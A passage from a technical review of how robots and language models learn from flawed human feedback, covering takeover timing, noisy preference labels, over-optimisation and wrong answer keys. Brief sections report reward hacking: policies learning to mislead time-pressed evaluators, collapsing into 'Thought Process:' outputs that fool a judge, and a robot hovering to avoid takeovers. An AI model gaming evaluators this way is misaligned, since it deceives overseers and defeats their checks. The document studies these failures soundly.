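*Q-OIL* also tested the common assumption that people intervene when the robot makes a bad move. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 training runs in total. A separately trained critic compared each robot action with the best one available. The robot's actions scored almost the same when people took over as at other times. People intervened after the robot had stalled or lost ground over the preceding steps, so a penalty on its last action often falls on a move that was no worse than usual.

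The critic also scored the participants' corrections lower than ordinary demonstrations. By the end of training, the robot favored different actions from the ones people had shown it, although both sets of actions succeeded about 70–80% of the time. For example, the robot might grasp an object from the left and a person from the right. Part of the gap in scores may arise because the critic undervalues styles of movement that were rare in its training data.

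*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that the robot's errors add up until they exceed the operator's tolerance, so a more tolerant operator intervenes later.

One person's tolerance also varies between viewings. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. For both, more than half of the marked times differed between viewings by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent. Their times differed by 20 to 50 frames in 39% of cases and by more than 100 frames in another 13% (100 frames is 3.3 seconds, or 33 actions for a robot arm that acts ten times a second).

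Two operators are too few to show how much people in general vary, and watching a recording is different from holding the controls. Still, both could easily have remembered a video by the fifth viewing, which should have made their answers more alike. The result also agrees with the study in which 90 participants rated the same robot clips twice and often changed their ratings.

### Learning a range of outcomes

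With inconsistent timing, the same action can lead to a takeover in one attempt and to success in another. An ordinary critic stores only the average of these outcomes. GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 just before a takeover. Suppose a quick push inserts the plug in half of the attempts and makes the operator take over in the other half, and for simplicity a takeover ends the attempt. The push's average return is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, though each attempt returns either 10 or −1. If a slow, careful alignment always succeeds after 30 steps, its return with a discount of 0.97 per step is 10 × 0.97³⁰ = 4.0, so the ordinary critic gives the push a higher value.

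GAINS learns a range of possible returns for each action:

1. Two critics each output 25 estimates of the return, from pessimistic to optimistic.
2. To update them, the algorithm pools their 50 estimates for the next step, sorts them and drops the highest two.
3. It discounts the remaining estimates and adds the current reward. These sums are the new training targets.
4. When the robot acts, it samples several actions from its policy and picks the one whose lower estimates have the highest average.

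Dropping the highest value estimates counters systematic overestimation. A policy favors actions with high estimated values, including those whose estimates are too high, and each update passes the error on to the estimates for earlier steps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues observed that robots kept returning to bad states even after repeated corrections, and attributed this to overestimation.

An asymmetric loss makes the estimates differ. For the estimate at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, the loss weights errors by 1 − τ when the estimate is too high and by τ when it is too low. At τ = 0.1, overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, so the estimate settles near the low end of the range. In step 4, the robot averages the estimates up to τ = 0.5 or τ = 0.7, depending on the task. In the plug example, the lower half of the outcomes are all −1 for pushing and all 4.0 for aligning,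 so the robot aligns the plug.

The loss grows with the square of an error up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. With the usual threshold of 1, an error of 10 changes the estimate no more than an error of 1 does. GAINS raises the threshold to 10, the size of the success reward, so that a rare success changes the estimate ten times as much.

When nearly all errors fall in the squared range, this change has the side effect of spreading the estimates for the push evenly between −1 and 10 instead of grouping them at the two real outcomes. The lower half then averages about 1.75, which is still below 4.0, so the robot makes the same choice.

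### How GAINS compares with other methods

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which people decided when to take over, but trained policies did the steering, so every method received corrections from the same source. The methods they compared with their own included RLIF, HIL-SERL and two that rely on imitation, AWAC and Sirius. AWAC copies stored actions more strongly the better they turned out, while Sirius weights each recording based on takeovers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave RLIF the success reward and safety penalties as well.

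GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials on a long task, pushing three boxes to their targets. It reportedly beat RLIF by 44%, AWAC by 63%, HIL-SERL by 67% and Sirius by 75%. It was also clearly the best at straightening a rope. AWAC did about as well as GAINS at picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, probably because expert steering is safe to imitate. When the researchers disturbed the trained robots mid-task, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average, 43% more than HIL-SERL.

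The box and rope tests may favour GAINS. A standard algorithm learned both tasks slowly and unstably, so the researchers used GAINS to train the policies that supplied the corrections. All the methods received these corrections, but the researchers had already seen GAINS master both tasks.

People also steered the real robots. Within 35 to 60 minutes, GAINS reached more than 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, and it finished faster than the operators had in their demonstrations. AWAC was unstable on the spoon task. RLIF did poorly with the USB plug, perhaps because the operator could not see the socket well and took over late or at the wrong moments. The researchers measured success over the latest ten attempts and counted any attempt with a takeover as a failure. They ran each method three times, which is too few to show how results would change with other operators.

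The researchers then removed parts of the method on the box task:

- Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot committed 28 more safety violations during training.
- With ordinary average values, success also fell clearly.
- With the usual loss threshold, success fell by 30.7%, although the robot committed fewer violations because it attempted less.

Too much caution also hurt performance. In the cube task, the robot's success rate after 4,000 steps was 10% lower when it considered only the lowest tenth of the estimates than when it used a level of 0.7.

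The largest of these losses concerns rare successes rather than takeovers. The researchers also did not compare inconsistent timing with consistent timing, so it is unclear how much of GAINS's lead comes from handling human inconsistency and how much from learning better in general. All the competing methods also used human input, so the experiments do not show how the robots would have performed without it.

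### Asking for help

Another approach is to relieve the operator of the timing decision. Xue, An and Yan (2025), in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, trained a second program, the gating agent, to decide when a person should take over. The person does three things at each request:

1. Says whether the request was justified.
2. Steers for a few steps, four in most of the experiments.
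3. Says whether this stretch of steering went better than the previous one.

The gating agent uses the two judgements to learn which requests help in the long run. The robot never copies the steering. It receives a reward of −1 for the action before each takeover, as in RLIF, but here the penalty doesn't depend on a person's reaction time.

The method, AGSA, is based on the idea that people judge better than they act. Programs of low, medium and high skill stood in for the person in tests on simulated walking robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, AGSA scored 83, 89 and 90 with these programs, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. RLIF scored 21, 16 and 12. However, the programs calculated their judgements from the true reward or from a trained critic, so the tests varied the quality of the steering but not of the judgements, on which AGSA depends most.

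Those judgements were useful for timing takeovers but unreliable as a direct reward. When Xue and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot on the reward model fitted to the comparisons, it averaged −3, slightly worse than a random policy, compared with 94 for the full method. The scores varied widely between runs. The researchers attribute the poor results to the reward model changing throughout training and having learned from human steering, which looked different from the robot's own behaviour.

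The researchers also tested AGSA with college students who had little or no experience with the driving simulator. They added random delays and speed changes to imitate remote operation. The table shows how the trained cars drove alone on new roads.

| Method | Training steps that needed a person | Success rate | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 7% | 2.2 |
| Imitated takeover timing | 47% | 0% | 1.9 |
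| PVP | 100% | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 100% | 19% | 3.9 |
| AGSA | 40% | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA succeeded twice as often as RLIF with less than half the human attention. Its cars collided or left the road more often per drive than RLIF's, perhaps because they got further. The students rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 out of 5 with AGSA and 4.7 with RLIF, and their stress at 2.0 and 4.3. The researchers trained each method three times and do not give the number of students, so these averages could come from a handful of people.

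*UniIntervene* (2026) also moves part of the decision to a program. On five real tasks with a robot arm, it needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and had an average success rate 8.6% higher.

### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover can also count as a comparison. At that moment the operator has rejected the action the robot was about to take and chosen another. *OHP-RL* stores both actions as a pair. Its preference loss for the robot's current action a is

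β(s) × (distance from a to the human action − distance from a to the rejected action).

Minimising this loss moves the policy towards the operator's actions and away from the actions the operator stopped. The weight β(s), called the gate, depends on the situation. Its training target is sigmoid(Q(s, human action) − Q(s, current robot action)). If the human action has a Q-value of 0.8 and the robot's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the robot's Q-value rises to 0.9 while the human's stays at 0.8, the target falls to 0.48.

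The gate can weaken bad advice but hardly ever removes it entirely. With a reward of at most 1, the two values differ by at most about 1, so the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. The ordinary reinforcement learning loss has to counteract the bad advice that remains. Without this loss, the success rate on a bell-pressing task fell from 100% to 34%, and with a constant gate of 0.5 it fell to 76%.

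The main competing method, SiLRI, comes from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. It limits how far the policy can depart from the operator's behaviour, and the limit in each situation depends on how uncertain the interventions are there. The table compares success rates after training, when the robot works without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
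|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |
| Move a sandbag, coarse corrections | – | – | 30% | 52% |

In the last row, the operator only moved the robot away from danger, without bringing it closer to the goal. SiLRI lost more than half of its success rate and OHP-RL about a quarter. This is direct evidence that the quality of corrections matters and that methods differ in how well they tolerate poor ones. But the researchers changed the corrections on purpose, and in the same way every time. They also didn't test the robot without corrections, so even SiLRI's 30% may be better than what the robot could have achieved by learning alone.

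### Runs that deteriorate

SiLRI's success rate with coarse corrections stayed low for a long time, rose sharply and then fell again. The rate rose and fell only once, so this was not oscillation, but a researcher who stopped at the peak would have reported a much better result.

RLIF deteriorated in a similar way when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran it in its original form, without a success reward. On the cabinet task it kept pace with their modified version for about 3,000 steps, then got rapidly worse. They explain that it was mainly learning to avoid takeovers and had nothing to guide it towards opening the door. A robot can avoid takeovers by hovering harmlessly, since the operator then has little reason to intervene.

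A takeover can also disturb the robot physically. *ROVE* (2026) cites research on dexterous robots in which a mismatch at takeover caused abrupt jumps in gesture and worse performance afterwards.

The collapse in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* had a different cause. The robots started from a policy trained on nearly 100 demonstrations, then practised four tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat. A run of failures made performance deteriorate rapidly, probably because the algorithm learned from the robot's latest attempts, which no longer included any good behaviour to reinforce.

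The researchers added demonstrations to stabilise training, and the value of these demonstrations depended on the operator who recorded them. The operator first watched the robot for some time, then recorded successful demonstrations for the situations where it usually failed. An operator who misjudged these situations would have recorded skills the robot already had. The researchers call human intervention "more of an art than a science" and list its dependence on the individual operator as a limitation.

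Without help during practice, the robots finished with an average success rate of 88%. The average rose to 98% when operators demonstrated solutions where the robot got stuck, and to 93% when the algorithm regularly replayed demonstrations. On the rice task, however, the final success rate was 70% with replay, compared with 100% without further human input. Each of these two rates comes from only ten trials. If the two policies were equally good, all three failures would fall on the replay side about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that replay does harm.

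### Live ratings from fifty people

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, had a favourable result. It recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Each watched a learner play three simple computer games and, without steering it, rated its play moment by moment by moving a mouse up or down over a window. After ten minutes, a network that had learned to predict the person's ratings took over the rating for another ten.

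The algorithm adds the rating to the game's own reward at every step. It assigns each rating to what happened one second earlier, or two seconds earlier in the bowling game, to allow for reaction time. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves and used the same delays for everyone.

In the two harder games, finding a treasure in a maze and catching an opponent, the algorithm's success rate was up to 30% higher with human feedback than without it. The guided learner also reached the unguided learner's level in less than half the time. In bowling, the advantage was slight. The 30% figure may apply to the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, since the researchers report their results separately. For all 50 people, they report that the guided learner outperformed the unguided one by "a large margin" but give no figure.

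In a third comparison, the researchers trained learners on an automatic rating, which experts had written and which had no noise or delay. These learners did better than those trained on human ratings, but the gap was smaller for the 15 top scorers than for the group as a whole. Learners trained on the flawed human ratings still did better than those given no feedback.

The design of the games probably limited how much harm bad ratings could do. In the maze, the learner loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. Ratings range from −1 to +1, so even constant praise only cancels the penalty for each step, and the learner cannot gain points by wandering around to collect praise. The mazes also gave so little reward that almost any hint about where to look was useful. The unguided learner eventually explored as efficiently as the guided one.

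People differed considerably as trainers. Those who were good at rotating and fitting shapes in their heads tended to produce better learners, and quick reactions helped in the chasing game. One reason for the differences may be that a fixed delay suits some people better than others.

### Training the teachers

Some human errors come from not knowing what the learner needs, and instruction can correct those. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked 20 novices to teach a small robot arm to reach a point. Each person saw eight combinations of a position and a movement and used a slider to give each one a reward. The ideal reward was

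−0.01 × (distance from target² + length of movement²), with lengths in millimetres.

This formula is not intuitive. If the gripper is 30 mm from the target, a movement that lands exactly on it receives −18, while staying still receives −9. The benefit of moving comes only later, because the arm avoids a further penalty for each step it would have spent away from the target. A novice who gives the highest mark to the movement that reaches the target therefore makes a systematic error.

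The arm's learning algorithm had to estimate eight unknown numbers from eight rewards, the minimum needed, so it could not average out random mistakes either. Half the participants practised on exercises that varied one factor at a time, with the ideal reward displayed beside their own. The other half did the same exercises without seeing the ideal reward.

In the guided group, errors in the rewards fell by 83%, and the arm's deviation from the ideal path fell by 89%. The unguided group did not improve significantly, so practice alone does not explain the gain. Each group had only ten people, but the effect on the arm was statistically significant (p = 0.013).

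The participants also taught the arm a second skill, reaching a line, without having received guidance on it. The guided group's reward errors fell by 64%, a clear sign that what they had learned carried over to a new skill. The arm's path error fell by 70%. Sun and colleagues present this as an improvement caused by the training, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They suggest that the measure was insensitive because several policies reach a line equally well.

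## Experiments on language models with wrong labels

Language models usually learn from large datasets that people have already labelled, so training the labellers is rarely an option. Researchers therefore study how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. They typically add varying numbers of errors to a dataset and train the same model on each version.

### Preference labels at every error rate

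In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the reference experiment on preference labels with a language model of only 770 million parameters. They trained a second model, with 11 billion parameters, on human preferences and treated its scores as the true measure of quality.

The smaller model first learned two tasks from examples, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. This starting policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped them into four pairs. A simulated teacher labelled the pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on the labels. The larger model then judged the trained policy's answers against the starting policy's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

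The teacher made one of three kinds of error:

- Random errors reverse labels at a fixed rate, as B-Pref's mistaken teacher does.
- Stochastic errors follow the sigmoid formula, as B-Pref's stochastic teacher does, and mostly affect close pairs.
- Gaussian errors come from adding random noise to each answer's true score before picking the higher one.

Up to an error rate of 30%, ten more wrong labels in every hundred lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting policy at an error rate of 45%, but at 50% it won fewer than half, so training had made it worse.

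The steep fall is consistent with random label flips. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of wrong labels. Going from 20% to 30% wrong labels multiplies the data needed by 2.25, while going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by 4, which a large dataset can make up for much less easily.

When 50% of the labels are wrong, they don't favour any particular answer, but each update still changes the model. Random changes to a policy that has learned from good examples probably make its writing worse more often than they improve it.

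Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of error at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. Their conclusion applies only to the types they tested. Below an error rate of 50%, all three teachers are more likely to be right than wrong on any pair, and none consistently prefers, for example, the longer answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, flips did depend on features of the answers, and an error rate of 10% left one policy worse than it started.

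### Why a stronger penalty failed and filtering helped

In Gao and colleagues' tests, a larger KL penalty generally did not protect the policy from bad labels, and in the summarising task it sometimes lowered the win rate. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the other 70% are still useful, and a stronger penalty limits how much the policy can learn from them. Higher dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising, significantly hurt performance.

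Filtering worked better. For each pair, the researchers computed the sigmoid of the gap between the two true scores and kept the pair only if the result exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of at least 1.39, removed more than half of the pairs but significantly improved the policy on both tasks when the errors were stochastic or Gaussian.

If the stochastic teacher gets 20% of the summary labels wrong overall, then with Gao and colleagues' settings its chance of error is 44% on a pair with a gap of 0.2, 18% at a gap of 1.39 and 3% at a gap of 3. Filtering out the close pairs therefore removes most of the errors. The filter did not help with random errors, which are as common on easy pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 hurt the policy in every case because it left too little data.

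The filter used the same scores that defined the right answers. Anyone with those scores could correct the labels directly, so the experiment gives an optimistic estimate of what filtering achieves. Developers don't have such scores and must estimate confidence in other ways, such as training several reward models and checking whether they agree.

### Over-optimisation

Wrong labels can do further damage when a separate reward model learns from them, because the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. For example, suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model overrates by 2 points, and that all other answers score the same. A policy that always used the phrase would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the starting policy. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty would be about 0.35 points, far less than the 2 points gained, so the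 optimal policy would use the phrase almost every time. With a weight of 0.5, it would use the phrase only about 5% of the time. The harm appears late because the phrase is rare at first, and training can reinforce only what the policy already produces.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) recorded such a pattern in *Two Minds Better Than One*, using a penalty weight of 0.05. They trained one reward model on clean labels and another on the same labels with 30% flipped at random, then used each to train a language model with about three billion parameters. In place of a human expert, a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the policies' answers during training.

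With the clean reward model, the expert score kept rising. With the noisy one, the score fell later in training, and the policy moved further from its reference than the policy trained with the clean model. The researchers published the expert score and the KL divergence for these runs. Over-optimisation also requires the learned reward to rise as quality falls, which is likely here because training maximises that reward.

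The policy trained with the clean reward model had a final win rate of 74.3%, and the other policy had 48.7%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so they cannot come from comparing the two policies with each other. Elsewhere, the paper gives the opponent as the "SFT targets", which could mean the starting policy's answers or the example answers it learned from.

A win rate of 48.7% would not prove that training did harm even if it had been measured against the starting policy, because the judge, a version of GPT-4, could also declare a tie. In another of the paper's tests, a policy won 32% of its comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. Training with a 30% error rate clearly gave worse results than training with clean labels, but the figures do not establish that it made the policy worse than it was at the start.

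### Two reward models that check each other

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, collaborative reward modelling (CRM), trains two reward models side by side. For each batch of labels, it takes three steps:

1. Each reward model calculates the probability of every recorded choice.
2. Each picks the labels with the highest probabilities. If the designer expects 30% of labels to be wrong, it picks 70% of the batch.
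3. Each then trains on the labels that the other picked.

The exchange, like TREND's cross-checking, can avoid the circularity of a filter such as RIME's. Accuracy was lower in a test where each reward model filtered its own data. CRM also sorts the labels before each pass through the data, so that both models learn from clear cases before difficult ones.

Some of the labels that filtering would remove are in the original human data. In one pair from a widely used dataset, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence. The answer labeled as better recommends a secure location that few people know about, while the other declines to help with illegal activity. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the half of the data with the lowest and steadiest losses, and it produced a better policy than a reward model trained on the full dataset.

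The next table shows how often reward models picked the better answer in RewardBench, a public test. The models were trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully selected dataset, with labels flipped at random.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 60.6% | 57.9% | 69.4% |

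With 40% of the labels flipped, the uniform correction did worse than no correction, even though the flips were random, as its theory assumes. This may be because its loss uses large weights at high error rates.

Zhang and colleagues also combined CRM with DPO, using two language models in place of the two reward models. The table shows their results for summaries of Reddit posts as wins, ties and losses.

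| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with CRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% / 35% / 14% | 52% / 31% / 17% |
| 20% | 40% / 32% / 28% | 48% / 33% / 19% |
| 40% | 29% / 35% / 36% | 43% / 36% / 21% |

With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 29% of comparisons and lost 36%. This is closer to a below-baseline result than the 48.7% is, but the test had only 300 prompts, so the difference is about 87 wins to 108 losses. If the two sides were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. At the same error rate, DPO won 70% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 13%, so the harm depends on the task.

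CRM needs an estimate of the error rate to decide how many labels to keep. The estimate need not be exact, since keeping from 70% to 90% of the labels gave competitive results. CRM also trains two models, which takes more computation than training one.

### Dividing one score among many words

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, which may contain hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments). A low score doesn't show which tokens caused it. Several methods therefore divide the score among the tokens. ABC does this according to the reward model's attention weights, and SCAR according to how much the score changes when tokens are added.

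In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing credit among individual tokens can amplify errors. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, but have no opinion about an isolated "the". Suppose every token in a 20-token sentence deserves a credit of 0.01, but each estimate has a random error of about 0.05, five times the credit itself. If each token instead receives the sentence's average estimate, independent errors partly cancel and the typical error falls to about 0.011.

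One illustrative run used a language model with nine billion parameters and a high learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Under ABC and SCAR, the reward swung up and down, then dropped below zero and stayed there for much of the training. With ABC, the policy also kept moving away from its reference, where it had started, as its reward got worse, and this distance began to jump sharply after about 450 steps.

This is a clearer case of oscillation than most experiments on flawed feedback, but it differs from over-optimisation, where the learned reward rises. A negative reward does not mean the result is below baseline, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues did not add wrong labels. They attribute the swings to noise in the preference signal, but the high learning rate also contributed, and a single run is not enough to separate the two effects.

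The proposed remedy, S2T-RLHF, divides the score among sentences in two stages. It first estimates each sentence's influence by replacing the sentence with alternative versions and measuring how the score changes. A bargaining formula then sets the sentences' shares by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their utilities. The logarithm falls steeply as a utility approaches zero, so the formula avoids leaving any sentence with almost nothing. For example, utilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a sum of −1.4, which is higher than the −4.6 given by 0.99 and 0.01.

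In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1. A token can therefore receive more than its neighbours but not more than its sentence's share. If an answer scores 2 and the sentence utilities are 1, 2 and 1, the sentences receive 0.5, 1 and 0.5. A token with a weight of 0.3 in the middle sentence then receives 0.3.

S2T-RLHF's reward stayed comparatively steady under the same high learning rate. Under ordinary conditions, Chen and colleagues measured the average step-to-step change in the training objective over three runs.

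| Division of the score | First 1,000 steps | Steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.0113 | 0.0111 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 | 0.0072 |

Most of the early benefit came from the sentence stage. The advantage was much smaller later in training, and the reported spread was larger than every average in the table. GPT-4o-mini preferred the final policy's answers in about 53% of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 36.5%. Each training step took 82% longer, mostly because the reward model had to score all the alternative sentences.

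### Errors that training makes worse

If a policy learns to exploit an evaluator's systematic error, the evaluator becomes less accurate during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this with evaluators who had only a few minutes to check each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but not more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 on programming tasks.

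An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low. The people made more errors after training because the policy had shifted towards wrong answers that they were likely to accept, not because they had become more careless. The GPT-4o update similarly shifted towards answers that users enjoyed.

Errors by an automatic judge can lead a policy to produce answers with almost no content. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, the judge tended to accept any answer that began with a typical opening for reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the policies settled on within about 170 steps.

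A model can also create a systematic error itself. Some methods use no answer key and instead treat the model's most common answer to each question as correct. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained this way ended up answering "1" to almost every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1. The most common answer was often right at first, but once one wrong answer became common, each round of training made it more common.

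### Large gains from wrong answer keys

In 2025, two groups reported results that seemed to show that label quality hardly matters for mathematics. Shao and co-authors trained language models with an answer key that was supposedly wrong on every problem. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose by up to 24% and came within 5% of the same model trained on correct answers.

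Lv and co-authors reversed rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they started from a model that solved 4.8% of MATH-500. It solved 75.9% after training with correct rewards and 72.0% after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. At 50% it learned nothing, as the J threshold predicts. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30%, even though J is still 0.4 there.

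The effect of random errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of answers or single answers. In a study by Plesner and co-authors that the same review covers, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

A likely reason is that GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group receives the same reward, as happens when all 16 answers to an easy question are right. Reversing all 16 rewards keeps them equal, so there is still no update, but reversing just one makes a right answer look like the only failure, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.87. If each reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, 81% of such groups would contain at least one reversed reward.

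### Re-checking the wrong key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the answer key that Shao and co-authors had used. It consisted of a language model's answers that an automatic check had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the check had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

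They then re-checked the full dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, and a program and a second language model compared the supposedly wrong answers with this list. This removed 16.4% of the problems and left 12,769. The researchers read a final sample of 100 and found no mistakes by the second model, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. If GPT-5 Pro missed a valid answer, that answer could still be among the supposedly wrong ones.

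Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was less accurate after training on the cleaned answer key than after training on correct answers. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on AIME and AMC, two sets of competition problems. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Training with the wrong answer key did no better than training with a reward for putting the final answer in a box. This suggests that much of the apparent gain came from learning the expected format, which requires no correct answers. Training made the model more consistent but did not enable it to solve more problems. It still scored above its starting policy when it had one attempt at each problem, but scored up to 6.1 points below it when it had several attempts and needed only one success.

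An answer key of random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 did much more damage. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting policy's, even though the researchers stopped training early because trial runs had collapsed by the end of the second pass through the data.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why an answer key that the model almost never matches does so much harm. Most groups contain no match and cause no update. When one answer out of 16 matches, it receives an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others receives −0.26. If the matching answer was a guess and the others were sound, the policy takes a large step towards guessing.

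### Why a fixed wrong key differs from random flips

Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of a faulty answer key, because an automatic checker with a wrong answer makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving eight right answers, four copies of its most common wrong answer, and four other wrong answers. The table shows the GRPO advantage for each kind of answer.

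| Reward | Right answers | Favourite mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All rewards reversed | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Key lists the favourite mistake | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Key lists an answer the model never gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a new random draw on each visit to this question reverses the rewards 40% of the time, a right answer gains six times and loses four times over ten visits, for a total of +2. If the answer key instead contains the model's most common mistake, the right answer loses every time, for a total of −5.8 if the model's answers stay the same. More visits therefore strengthen the right answer when the reversals are random, but strengthen the mistake when it is in the key.

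*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), in the last row of the table, calls a wrong label active if the model can produce that answer and inactive if it cannot. Human errors can be of either kind. A typo such as 714 for 174 is probably inactive, while a mistake that both people and models tend to make is active.

Zhu and Kang's main answer key consisted entirely of the most harmful kind of active labels, because its wrong answers came from the model being trained. The model earned a 149% higher average reward with this key than with the correct one, because it could reproduce its own mistakes more easily than correct solutions. Its answers were also 5% to 24% shorter. A key with the same share of human typing errors would probably have done less harm.

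The paper on active and inactive labels proposes replacing a suspicious label with the model's majority answer as the model's reasoning improves. This can work if training on other questions teaches the model enough that its majority answer is right where the label is wrong. But relying on majority answers is risky while they are still often wrong, as the model that learned to answer "1" shows.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half of the answer key wrong. None beat the ordinary version by more than 2 points on all benchmarks, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with a correct key. One of them, PGFC, corrects rewards for known error rates, and the researchers gave it the true rates. PGFC assumes that errors are independent of the question, which is not true of a fixed key.

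### How general the damage is

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more tolerance for the same type of error. The researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistake. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, results in most settings stayed close to those with all answers correct. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but deteriorated on graph problems when 50% or more were wrong. Llama deteriorated in mathematics and science starting at 50%.

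Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. A model that keeps its gains is still better than its starting policy, and so was Zhu and Kang's model with one attempt per problem. They object that it was much worse than a model trained on correct answers. A model that loses a few points at an error rate of 30% can be both better than its starting policy and worse than a model trained on correct answers.

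The choice of model also matters. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same at every error rate, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. Qwen's lower reward on faulty answer keys means that it often failed to reproduce the wrong answers, which probably protected it. Zhu and Kang tested synthetic errors only on a Qwen model, so similar errors might harm Llama more.

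Some of the original gains may come from test questions that the model had seen before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained three models with incorrect rewards and compared them on six benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed at low accuracy. The researchers also gave an earlier Qwen model only the beginning of each test question and had it complete the text. It became much better at this for questions that it had learned to answer correctly during training with incorrect rewards, which suggests that the training had brought out memorised material.

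*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a study that ran a more direct test on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave sustained gains on these problems, but random or incorrect rewards did not. The study also found smaller gains from faulty rewards on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, and tentatively attributed them to better formatting or to skills the model already had.

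### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's last experiment used real human mistakes from BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that is supposed to retrieve the answer. They randomly selected 600 training items. One researcher proposed corrections where necessary, a second checked them, and another settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

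They then trained five language models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected items. A model earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the one in the dataset. The test set was a separate part of BIRD, in which another group had corrected about a third of the items. Models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected data.

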